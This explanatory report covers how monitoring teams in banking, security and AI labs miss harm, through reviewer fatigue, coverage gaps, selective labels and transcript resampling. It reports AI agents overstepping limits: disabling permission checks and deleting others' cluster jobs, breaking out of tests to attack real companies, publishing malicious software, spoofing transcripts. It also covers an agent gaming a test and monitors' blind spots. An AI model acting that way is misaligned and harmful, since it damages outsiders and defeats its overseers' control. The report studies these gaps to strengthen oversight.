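| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two-thirds. Turan also found that escalating less makes a tired reviewer harder to exploit deliberately.

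The best shares are so high because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous. In a normal fleet, reviewing everything would be much worse. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, with the harmful ones spread evenly among them. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 would catch about 24% of the harmful ones, according to the formula with C = 25. If the reviewer instead sees only the alarms from a monitor with auto mode's 83% detection rate and 0.4% false-positive rate, about four of those alarms will be false. As long as there are also few real alarms, the reviewer stays fresh and catches every harmful action the monitor flags, or 83% of all the harmful actions.

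Turan states in the paper that the fatigue curve is assumed, not measured in real people. The result follows from that assumption, and with a capacity of 125, escalating everything would let nothing through. The formula counts only how many cases the reviewer has seen, so it leaves out recovery after a break and the rare-target effect.

Its most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on. If reviewers like that could overrule the monitor, they would approve most of the actions it had correctly flagged, and the overall detection rate would drop from 83% to about 14%. People would probably check a flagged action more carefully, but a company should test this before letting a quick human approval override a block.

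People also don't always agree on what is dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Some apparent misses may therefore be disagreements about acceptable risk.

### What might help

Asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions is promising. An agent about to delete 14 old branches could ask for approval once instead of 14 times, with a list showing which branches contain unfinished work. This reduces habituation and gives the reviewer enough context to make an informed choice. But a reviewer can miss one bad item in a long list, and the agent may not follow the approved plan, so an automatic monitor still has to check its actions.

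A cap on how many alerts each person reviews would limit hurried decisions. The company would then have to decide whether to block, delay or allow the actions nobody has time to review, and should record them as unreviewed. The right cap depends on the work. Turan's capacity figures are assumptions, and the drop after 50 requests in Anthropic's study was for quick approvals, so it may be a poor guide to 10-minute investigations.

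Rotating reviewers should help with loss of vigilance. A SOC could also move analysts between triage and other work, such as improving detection rules, which would give them variety and growth that repetitive alerts don't provide. Rotation would do little about the problem of rare targets, because a fresh reviewer faces the same low rate of real cases.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to get people to miss fewer rare targets. Making people answer more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Only short bursts of searching with many targets, along with feedback on each answer, improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. A SOC could try something similar with planted test cases.

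Letting reviewers fix bad rules addresses the source of the repetition. An analyst who has closed the same benign alert 50 times knows better than most people what is wrong with the rule behind it. Fixing that rule would save everyone time and give the analyst some of the control and skilled work that Sundaramurthy and colleagues found lacking.

However, a tired reviewer may use that power to silence a correct alert, much as Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags. One compromise is to let any reviewer propose a rule change, then have a second person check which known real cases the new rule would have missed before approving it.

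## Activity that no monitor checks

A monitor can raise alerts only about activity it receives. Coverage is the share of activity that any monitor examines. If harm is equally common in the examined activity and the rest, then:

**Share of harm flagged = coverage × detection rate**

A monitor that checks a quarter of all activity and detects 83% of the harm in what it checks will flag about 21% of all harm. Detecting all the harm in that quarter would raise the total to only 25%, while checking all activity at the same detection rate would raise it to 83%.

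Harm may also be more common in unmonitored activity. Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' work, but half of the harmful actions happen in the other 5%. Even a perfect monitor would then flag only half of the harmful actions. Criminals make this worse when they learn which channels nobody checks and move to them.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, pleaded guilty to conspiring to break anti-money-laundering law and to launder money. According to the US Department of Justice, the bank's automated monitoring left out 92% of its transaction volume from January 2018 to April 2024, or about $18.3 trillion.

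The bank did not monitor domestic transfers through ACH, a network that Americans use for wages and bills. It also left out most cheques and many other types of transaction. When it began to offer Zelle, a service for quick payments between people, it did not make sure that its monitoring covered those payments. It added no new monitoring rules from at least 2014 until late 2022.

Regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about these problems. But senior executives enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", which meant the budget should not grow from year to year, even though profits and risks were growing. The bank postponed or cancelled improvements to its monitoring.

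A fixed budget gives a team a reason to leave gaps in coverage, because monitoring another type of transaction produces more alerts that somebody has to investigate. If TD's alerts had risen in proportion to the value it monitored, full coverage would have produced more than 12 times as many. Unmonitored transactions never add to the backlog, so a team can appear to be keeping up while it misses most of the activity.

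Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. The gap in automated monitoring doesn't fully explain this. The largest network relied on big cash deposits, which the Justice Department did not name among the transaction types excluded from monitoring, and it gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

### Maps of what a SOC can detect

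A SOC usually keeps a list of the machines and services that send it logs, and how long it stores those logs. Many SOCs also use ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. The catalogue is a grid that groups techniques by purpose, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. The SOC colours in each technique for which it has a detection rule, and the blank cells show where it may need new ones.

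A coloured cell on a coverage map can give a false sense of security. For example, a SOC may have a rule that recognises one well-known program for stealing passwords from a computer's memory, but attackers can use others. Suppose the rule recognises half of the methods in use, 70% of the company's computers send the necessary logs, and the rule works properly 90% of the time. It would flag about 32% of these thefts, though the map would show the technique as covered.

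*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of three commercial security products and one public collection. The researchers found that two products could both cover a technique without detecting the same real threats. They also found many techniques that no rule could realistically detect, so covering every technique in the framework isn't a sensible goal.

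A company that uses agents could begin by listing every way an agent can run, including coding tools on staff computers, scheduled jobs, training runs, safety tests, and agents that other agents start. For each one, the company needs to know whether it keeps the transcripts, which monitor reads them, and how many the monitor reads.

### Anthropic's internal monitors

Anthropic gave unusually detailed figures for its own monitoring coverage in its August 2026 risk report, which describes events up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes a shortened version in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic has two main offline monitors for its staff's use of AI. One uses Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only the monitored model's output, including its reasoning. The other uses Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt, which shows what the user asked for.

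| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Output | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Actions in the most common coding software that might have a large effect | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
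| Any traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |
| Anything the output monitor flags | Prompt and output | All |

These rates apply to most but not all staff. Anthropic also leaves out steps in which the model doesn't use a tool, and some use unrelated to coding, though it logs most of that use.

The output monitor covers much more but has less context. As with the deleted branches, whether a command is harmful can depend on what the user asked for. The second monitor can check this, and ai.rud.is reports that this monitor reads roughly half of the text from agent software at some point.

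The automated second stage reduces false positives by a factor of about 185, and researchers still read only around 50 transcripts a week. According to thezvi, this filter also discarded most of the true positives in two of the cases Anthropic reported. Even with high coverage at the first stage, a person may never see the harm.

Sampling a small share of actions can reveal repeated behaviour but will usually miss a single event. If a fleet of agents makes the same mistake 10,000 times a day, a monitor that reads 0.02% of their actions will see about two examples. The same monitor has a one in 5,000 chance of seeing something an agent does only once. thezvi nevertheless argues for giving every kind of output some chance of review, however harmless it seems, because a model could learn to recognise an area that nobody checks.

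The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic that it sampled at a rate of 0.2%, according to ai.rud.is. Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs in total. A monitor that read a random 0.2% of whole runs would have had about a 1% chance of reading at least one of them.

Suppose individual exchanges were picked instead, and 20 of a run's 1,000 exchanges showed a break-in. The monitor would read two exchanges on average, but it would have only a 4% chance of reading any of those 20. It could still notice the break-in from a later exchange whose prompt repeated what had happened.

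Anthropic wrote on 31 August that the main gap in its monitoring had been evaluations (tests of its models), especially those built by other companies. It had since expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

Companies other than Anthropic have such gaps too. METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without any human's knowledge, despite the companies' safeguards.

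### The agents that deleted other people's jobs

An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company neither logged nor monitored this employee's use of AI. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and no monitor covered them either. One of these agents deleted many jobs running on the cluster.

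Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but ai.rud.is notes that the company can't confirm this without a record. If the agent had copied files instead, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

New blocking controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. This is sensible, because a rule that requires monitoring is of little use if staff can start an unmonitored agent.

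### The classifier that was off for 11 months

Another gap affected Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. From May 2025, classifiers were supposed to block requests for help making such weapons. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026 these classifiers did not work on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. By then, about 50,000 people had produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

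The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers flagged, so there was nothing to review. A SOC can set an alarm for a log source that suddenly stops sending data, but that would not have helped here because the setting had been wrong from the start, so there was no earlier log volume to compare with.

Comparing the number of exchanges the platform handled with the number of results in the classifier log would have revealed the problem. If the first is 133 million and the second is zero, something is wrong. A company can make the same comparison for every route to its models, but only if the classifier logs every exchange it checks. If it logs only the harmful ones, an empty log could mean either that the classifier is broken or that it found no harm.

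Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from red-team exercises, in which people deliberately asked for harmful material.
- 62 came from other work.

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-team transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

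This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-team transcripts. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, up to about 34 of the 378 could have been misuse, at 95% confidence. A malicious contractor would also be hardest to spot in this group. Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. It still considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also concluded that it was more likely to have other gaps of this kind.

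### Look-backs and threat hunting

Banks also search old records after they discover a gap, and regulators sometimes order them to. In a typical look-back, the bank or an outside consultant chooses a period and a set of accounts, runs corrected rules over the old transactions, and investigates the alerts. The bank then files any suspicious activity reports it should have filed at the time. The money is usually gone by then, but the reports may help the police with a current case.

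In security, threat hunting is a search that starts with a suspicion instead of an alert. A hunter might suppose that an intruder is using a stolen account to copy data at night, then search the logs for large transfers at unusual hours. A hunt can also start with outside news, such as when another company publishes the network address that attackers used against it and a SOC searches its own records for the same address. When a hunt finds something, the SOC can turn the search into a permanent rule.

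Both methods need old records. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from customers' use of its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Some customers had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. A 30-day retention period improves detection, but it would be too short for harm that comes to light after three months.

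### Four break-ins during tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test prompted Anthropic's largest look-back, a review of its own tests that began two days later. Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to Anthropic (2026) that the earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

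The company first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took a password from an outside system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information |
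| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, then used passwords leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |

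One outside company, Irregular, built all of these tests. The model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The January model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address. It tried to abandon the task, but the test software prevented it from doing so. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the run ended only when the model used up its computing budget. A person watching the run could have stopped it much earlier.

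Anthropic (2026) blames the missed batch on agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant transcripts. It chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search never identified the missed transcripts as ones with internet access, so the look-back had a coverage gap of its own. Starting with a full list of test runs and accounting for each one would have been safer.

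### From 481 million transcripts to four incidents

Anthropic then ran the much wider search mentioned earlier, which included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to hacking, training environments, and logs from agents that other agents had started. An initial scan flagged transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed only those.

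| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts searched | 481 million | |
| Transcripts sent to Claude | 9.2 million | 1.9%, or 1 in 52 |
| Runs in the four incidents | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |

The first stage removed 98% of the transcripts, but the remaining 9.2 million were far too many for people to read. At five minutes each, they would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work.

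The seven runs were about one in every 69 million transcripts. In the original search, six of 141,000 runs were part of an incident, or one in 23,500. That rate is nearly 3,000 times higher because the original search concentrated on tests where the models might have had internet access. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour. Adding millions of transcripts from sealed environments would lower the overall rate without making any model safer.

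The wide search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that there were not hundreds of similar cases in the transcripts, but it can't rule out a few. If the search had only a 50% chance of finding each incident, it would still have found all four about 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, finding four out of four is consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%.

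Even this calculation may be too generous. Anthropic knew about the incidents when it designed the search, and all of them came from the same kind of test, so a different kind of break-in might be harder to find. The search could also have missed an incident whose transcript contained no obvious sign of internet access, because that transcript would have been discarded before reaching Claude. Reading a random sample of the 472 million discarded transcripts would help estimate how many incidents were missed, but if there were only a handful, the sample could easily include none of them.

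The result also covers only one kind of harm. The initial scan might have missed an agent that deleted important files without using the internet. The result does not rule out less serious cases either. In its separate review of recent tests, Anthropic found that models had exploited various configuration errors, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

Claude's judgement is another possible weakness. The 9.2 million transcripts included reasoning by other Claude models. Anthropic found that such reasoning could mislead some of its newer monitors, which would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

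Finally, a search of transcripts is reliable only if the transcripts are genuine. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Network records can provide a separate check, because they show which outside systems a machine contacted, regardless of what the agent's transcript contains. In a letter from Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress had also asked Anthropic about evidence other than transcripts.

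### Who checks the coverage

A company has an interest in believing that its monitoring is complete, so government examiners can inspect a bank's records and test whether its monitoring system receives the transactions it should. Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required the banks it supervises to identify every relevant source of data and check that the data reaches the monitoring system completely and accurately. The board or a senior officer must certify compliance every year.

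Inspections don't guarantee repairs, as the years of warnings to TD Bank show. But US authorities can impose penalties that a bank can't ignore. TD agreed to pay about $3 billion in total, accepted outside monitors, and had to cap its US banks' assets at their existing level of about $434 billion.

AI companies have much more control over their inspectors. When METR assessed four developers, it let each company withdraw without public notice until the company had approved the release of its private information. Companies could also remove such information from the report, but they could not veto the report itself. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its decisions, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

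For the four break-ins, Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. This should let METR check whether the wide search missed anything, instead of reading only what Anthropic selected. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

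OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It admitted METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Examiners have the legal power to inspect a bank without its agreement, while these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies. The AI evaluators can also publish their findings, whereas US law keeps most of a bank examiner's findings confidential.

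Some secrecy about coverage is reasonable. Anthropic removed the details of certain weaknesses from its public risk report to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. An evaluator with full access could still publish how much activity each monitor checks, and whether the company has fixed the gaps it knew about, without explaining how to exploit them.

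## How a monitoring team learns what it missed

The detection rate is hard to measure because it depends partly on harm that raised no alert. A team can count the harmful cases it caught, but it learns about the others only if somebody reports them or a later search finds them. Each finding gives the team a label, which is a record of whether a case was harmful. Teams use labels to measure a detector and to train the next one, so missing labels affect both.

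### Where labels come from

Card fraud teams get more labels than most. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious payments, so the team soon learns which of those were fraudulent. Such reviews take from several minutes to a few hours, according to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), which warns that the reviewers' decisions are not always reliable.

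Other labels come from customers who dispute a payment, often weeks later. After a fixed period, such as a month, the system labels every undisputed payment as genuine, including small frauds that the cardholder never noticed. Some customers also dispute purchases they really made, so the system labels some genuine payments as fraud.

Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, which limits how long the labels can take to arrive. But fraud can change in the meantime. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that, until the labels arrive, a team can notice such a change only if the payments start to look different.

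Banks learn much less about money laundering. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that most law enforcement agencies did not record how they used suspicious activity reports or whether the reports affected a case. FinCEN therefore couldn't tell banks which reports were useful. A 2021 law required the Justice Department to give the Treasury yearly figures on the use of the reports, including how often they contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies the department contacted for its first annual report supplied these figures, though the second annual report had more statistics. Without outcomes, a bank usually has to train its software on its own investigators' decisions about whether to file a report.

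Companies often hear about a security breach from somebody else. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers breaches that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. In ransomware cases, where attackers need to contact the victim to demand money, the victim first heard from them 44% of the time.

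Spies have no reason to reveal themselves, and the median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days before anyone found it, compared with 14 days for intrusions overall. Intrusions using one stealthy program lasted 393 days on average. Companies typically keep logs for only 90 days, so some of them could not find out how the intruder had got in. These figures exclude breaches that nobody has discovered.

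Each source of labels affects the next detector differently:

| Source of labels | What it tends to miss | Likely effect on the next detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholders' disputes | Small frauds that nobody notices | It learns that similar payments are genuine |
| Investigators' checks of alerts | Fraud that never looked suspicious | It gets better mainly at familiar kinds of fraud |
| Decisions to file a suspicious activity report | Laundering that investigators wrongly cleared | It copies the investigators' mistakes |
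| Reports from outsiders and attackers | Quiet intrusions | It favours attacks that eventually reveal themselves |

### Decisions that hide their own results

A detector that blocks actions can also prevent a team from learning whether the blocks were right. If a bank refuses a payment, no cardholder will dispute it, so the bank may not find out whether it was fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective-label problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that it arises because the data for judging a new system come from decisions made under the old one.

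Courts and lenders have the same problem. A court can see whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether a detained one would have. A lender sees repayments only from the applicants it approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found that testing a lending model only on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of its accuracy for all applicants.

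Comparing detained defendants with similar released ones doesn't fully solve the problem. As *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, the judge may have relied on information that is not in the data. For example, the judge may have seen differences in court between two defendants whose records are identical.

### Training on analysts' feedback

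Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how delayed and selective labels affect fraud detection, using more than 75 million online card payments by European customers. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. The payments came from two datasets, one covering September 2013 to January 2014 and the other August 2014 to May 2015.

In the main experiment, investigators could check 100 cards a day, and their feedback was available immediately. The labels for all other payments arrived a week later. The researchers trained the detector on different sets of labels, then measured how many of the 100 cards it ranked highest each day had been used for fraud.

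| Labels used for training | Cards with fraud, 2013–14 | Cards with fraud, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 21% | 25% |
| Feedback and delayed labels, mixed together | 22% | 25% |
| All recent payments, as if every label arrived at once | 25% | 30% |
| Feedback only | 32% | 32% |
| One model for each kind of label, with their scores averaged | 35% | 37% |

Training one model on both kinds of label barely helped, because the delayed labels greatly outnumbered the feedback. Training a separate model on each kind and averaging their scores worked best. A model trained on feedback alone beat one trained as if every label arrived immediately, which is unrealistic, probably because the feedback concerned payments similar to those the detector had to rank at the top.

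However, the feedback-only model was the worst at ranking the full set of payments. In the later dataset, it ranked a random fraudulent payment above a random genuine one 87% of the time, compared with 94% for the model trained on delayed labels. It had learned to distinguish fraud from other suspicious payments but had learned less about ordinary ones. A team that measured only the precision of its alerts would miss this weakness.

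The researchers tried to correct the bias by giving more weight to payments that investigators were unlikely to check, but this made the alerts worse. In the later dataset, 26% of the feedback-only model's top 100 cards had fraud, down from 32% without the correction. The correction reduced the influence of the riskiest payments, which were the most useful for finding more fraud. It also couldn't recover information about payments that investigators had no chance of checking.

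Checking some payments at random would help a fraud team learn what it missed. But Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests for random checks, because each check would take time away from a riskier payment.

### Letting some blocked payments through

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, explains how the payments company Stripe dealt with selective labels. Stripe's software gives each payment a fraud score. Suppose it blocks payments that score above 50, and a year later the company trains a new model in the same way. The new model performs much worse because the old one has been blocking so much of the fraud that there are few examples to learn from.

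Stripe's basic remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, then wait to see which ones customers disputed. It allowed about 60 days for disputes to arrive. Each payment let through in this way represents 20 similar ones, so it gets a weight of 20. In general, the weight is one divided by the payment's chance of being let through:

**Estimated number of frauds = sum of 1 / p over every fraud observed**

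Here p is the chance that the company let that payment through. This is called inverse-probability weighting. Manapat works through an example with a million payments:

| | Payments | Let through | Frauds observed | Weight of each | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The model flagged about 80,000 of an estimated 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Its precision was 80%, so it would normally block about 20,000 genuine payments. Stripe also used the weights when training new models, so that the few high-scoring payments it had let through represented all those it had blocked.

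The weighting works here because Stripe chose the probabilities itself and gave every payment some chance of going through. In the card experiment, the researchers had to correct for a selection process they didn't control.

If each of the 4,000 frauds let through cost $200, the test would cost $800,000. Stripe can reduce this cost by letting through more of the payments that score just above the threshold, where it is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. Stripe can also use the same records to estimate how a different threshold would have performed, without running a new test.

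But a payment with a one in 10,000 chance of going through has a weight of 10,000, so a single fraud can change the estimate a lot. When Stripe calculated its detection rate over the previous 90 days, the figure jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the period. The method also assumes that the cases are independent. A thief may try the same card 10 times, so Manapat recommends deciding once whether to block a whole checkout session, instead of deciding on each attempt separately.

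### Sampling below the alert threshold

Anti-money-laundering teams can look for missed cases without letting extra transactions through, because the transactions they review have already happened. In below-the-line testing, a bank investigates a sample of activity that fell just below the threshold for an alert.

Suppose a rule flags customers who deposit more than $10,000 in cash over two weeks. The bank might draw 200 customers at random from those who deposited between $8,000 and $10,000. Investigators then investigate each one like a normal alert, ideally without knowing whether it was above or below the threshold. If 10 of the 200 deserve a suspicious activity report, and the rate just above $10,000 is similar, the threshold is probably too high. If none do, the bank has some reason to keep the threshold, although at 95% confidence, up to about 1.5% of the customers in that range could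 still deserve a report.

This practice tests whether the threshold is in the right place, but not whether the rule detects the right behaviour. A customer who launders money through cheques would never appear in the sample. The label is also only an investigator's opinion.

A wider random sample can find cases that are nowhere near a threshold. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes auditing a random share of the transactions that software would otherwise approve or block on its own. The software may decide a group of cases only while recent audits show its error rate is low enough. In simulations on three datasets, it could decide 67% to 84% of cases, assuming fraud did not change over time. People still had to review 24% to 46% of cases, including the audits.

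Auditing more cases produces the evidence for further automation sooner, but too many audits use up the time that automation was supposed to save. Deng also proves that old audits can't guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast fraud changes. With AI agents, a model update can make earlier audit samples out of date.

### Estimating how many harmful sessions a monitor missed

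Suppose a company's agents complete 1 million sessions that no monitor flags. Reviewers read 2,000 of them, chosen at random, and find one harmful session. The best estimate of the total is:

**Missed sessions = unflagged sessions × harmful sessions found / sessions read**

This gives an estimate of 1,000,000 × 1 / 2,000, or 500 missed cases. But one case is very little evidence, so the 95% range is wide, from about 13 to 2,800. If the reviewers had found none, there could still be about 1,500 missed cases.

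This uncertainty also affects the detection rate. If alerts led the company to 600 other harmful sessions in the same period, its monitor caught about 55% of all harmful sessions, but the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 98%.

A larger sample would narrow the range. If reviewers read 20,000 sessions and found 10 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 500, but the range would be 240 to 920. At five minutes a session, one person would need about a month to read the first sample and most of a year to read the second. For very rare harm such as sabotage, even the larger sample could show only that the harm isn't common.

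Reviewers' mistakes greatly affect the estimate when harm is this rare. If they wrongly call one harmless session in 1,000 harmful, they will report about two false cases in a sample of 2,000, which would add 1,000 to the estimated number of missed sessions. A second reviewer should therefore check every case the first one finds. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful sessions they read, the true total is about twice the estimate.

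The company could also read more of the sessions that scored just below the alert threshold. Suppose there are 20,000 of these and 980,000 others, and reviewers read 1,000 from each group. If they find 10 harmful sessions in the first group, each represents 20, so the monitor probably missed about 200 there. If they find none in the second group, it could still contain up to about 2,900. The near-threshold sample finds more harm for the same effort, but most of the uncertainty about how many sessions the monitor missed is in the second group.

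### Actions that a monitor has blocked

A company can read unflagged sessions safely because they are already over, but letting blocked actions run can cause harm. If the company copied Stripe and let 5% of them run, the fleet in the earlier example would carry out about 2,000 harmless actions and 0.4 harmful ones a day, or about 150 harmful actions a year. At $100,000 each, those would cost about $15 million a year.

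The average also hides the worst cases. The loss on a card payment can't exceed its value, but an agent could delete a company's only copy of its data or break into the computer of an outsider who never agreed to take part in the test. It might be reasonable to allow small, easily undone changes at random, but not actions like these.

A company can often judge an agent's action without letting it run. Whether a payment is fraudulent depends on who made it, which the payment record may not show. When an agent's command is blocked, however, a reviewer can see the user's request and everything the agent did beforehand. That is often enough to judge the command, and the reviewer can also ask the user whether they wanted it.

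If the effect of the command is unclear, the company can run it in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system, as Caper does. This works well for deleting files, changing a copied database or installing software, but less well for sending an email, making a payment or changing a live service, because the sandbox can't show how people and outside systems would respond.

A sandbox is also less reliable if the agent keeps working in it. Anthropic built a simulated version of one of its four break-ins, and Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In every such run, the model had described the situation as at least partly fake, so it might have acted differently if it had believed everything was real. Running only a single blocked command in the sandbox avoids this problem, because the agent chose the command beforehand.

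### Why labels are harder to get for agents

Fraud teams can learn what they missed from cardholders who spot fraud on their bank statements and report it. Teams monitoring AI agents may have no such regular source of reports. A user will probably notice a missing code branch, but not a slightly weaker security setting. If the agent affects an outsider, that person may not know an agent was involved. In cases of misuse, the user is causing the harm and won't report it.

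It is risky to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that an agent's session was harmless, because a security hole in code the agent wrote might go unnoticed for years. A bank can treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a payment was legitimate after a month or two, because most fraud victims will have complained by then.

People may also disagree about the label, as the simulated reviewers in Turan's study did. Two people can agree on every fact in a transcript but disagree on whether "clean up the project" gave the agent permission to delete a file. Recording such a case as disputed is better than treating the first reviewer's opinion as the truth. A company should also record separately whether an action was unauthorised and whether it caused damage.

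Some harmful actions look like successes to the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent changes the test so that the program passes. The user sees a passing test, thanks the agent and closes the task. If the company treats user satisfaction as evidence of good work, it will train its next monitor to treat this kind of cheating as harmless.

A company could look for these cases by including successful tasks in its random samples. It could also recheck some of those tasks a few months later to see whether anyone had to repair the agent's work.

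### Rerunning an agent from a chosen point

Transcripts give investigators of AI agents a big advantage. A SOC often has to reconstruct an intrusion from scattered logs, and a bank sees little of a customer's life beyond the account. A complete transcript avoids most of this difficulty. The company can also restart the same model partway through the transcript to test what made it act as it did, a method Anthropic calls resampling.

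One of its investigations concerned Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The model might have done this because it thought the company was fake, or because it thought it had permission. Rerunning the transcript can help distinguish these explanations:

1. Cut the transcript shortly before the harmful action.
2. Run the model from that point many times without changing anything, to see how often it does the same thing.
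3. Change one piece of evidence, such as adding a record that shows the company is real.
4. Run the model many times again. If it needs to take several steps, have another model invent the results of its commands so that nothing reaches a real system.
5. Have a grader, usually an AI model, classify what happened in each run, then compare the rates.

| Change to the transcript | Only read public pages or user data | Tried to change data, bypass a login or scan the system | Left the company alone |
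|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Added a record of a real business registered years ago | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Added a notice that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 77% |
| Added a direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Showing that access was forbidden made a large difference, but showing that the company was real made almost none. This suggests that the model attacked because it assumed it had permission, so clearer limits on the task might have prevented the attack.

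The same method gave a more worrying result for Claude Mythos 5. Just before the model committed to publishing malicious software, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger evidence. Explicitly stating that it had reached a live system on the public internet did stop it from using its original route.

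Anthropic also varied when it reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to access. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A single warning at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the end.

Reruns can also show that a good outcome was lucky. The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to 10 actions, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. In another test, Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it gave up every time within four steps of losing its original target. An easy way to stop might therefore have prevented the attack.

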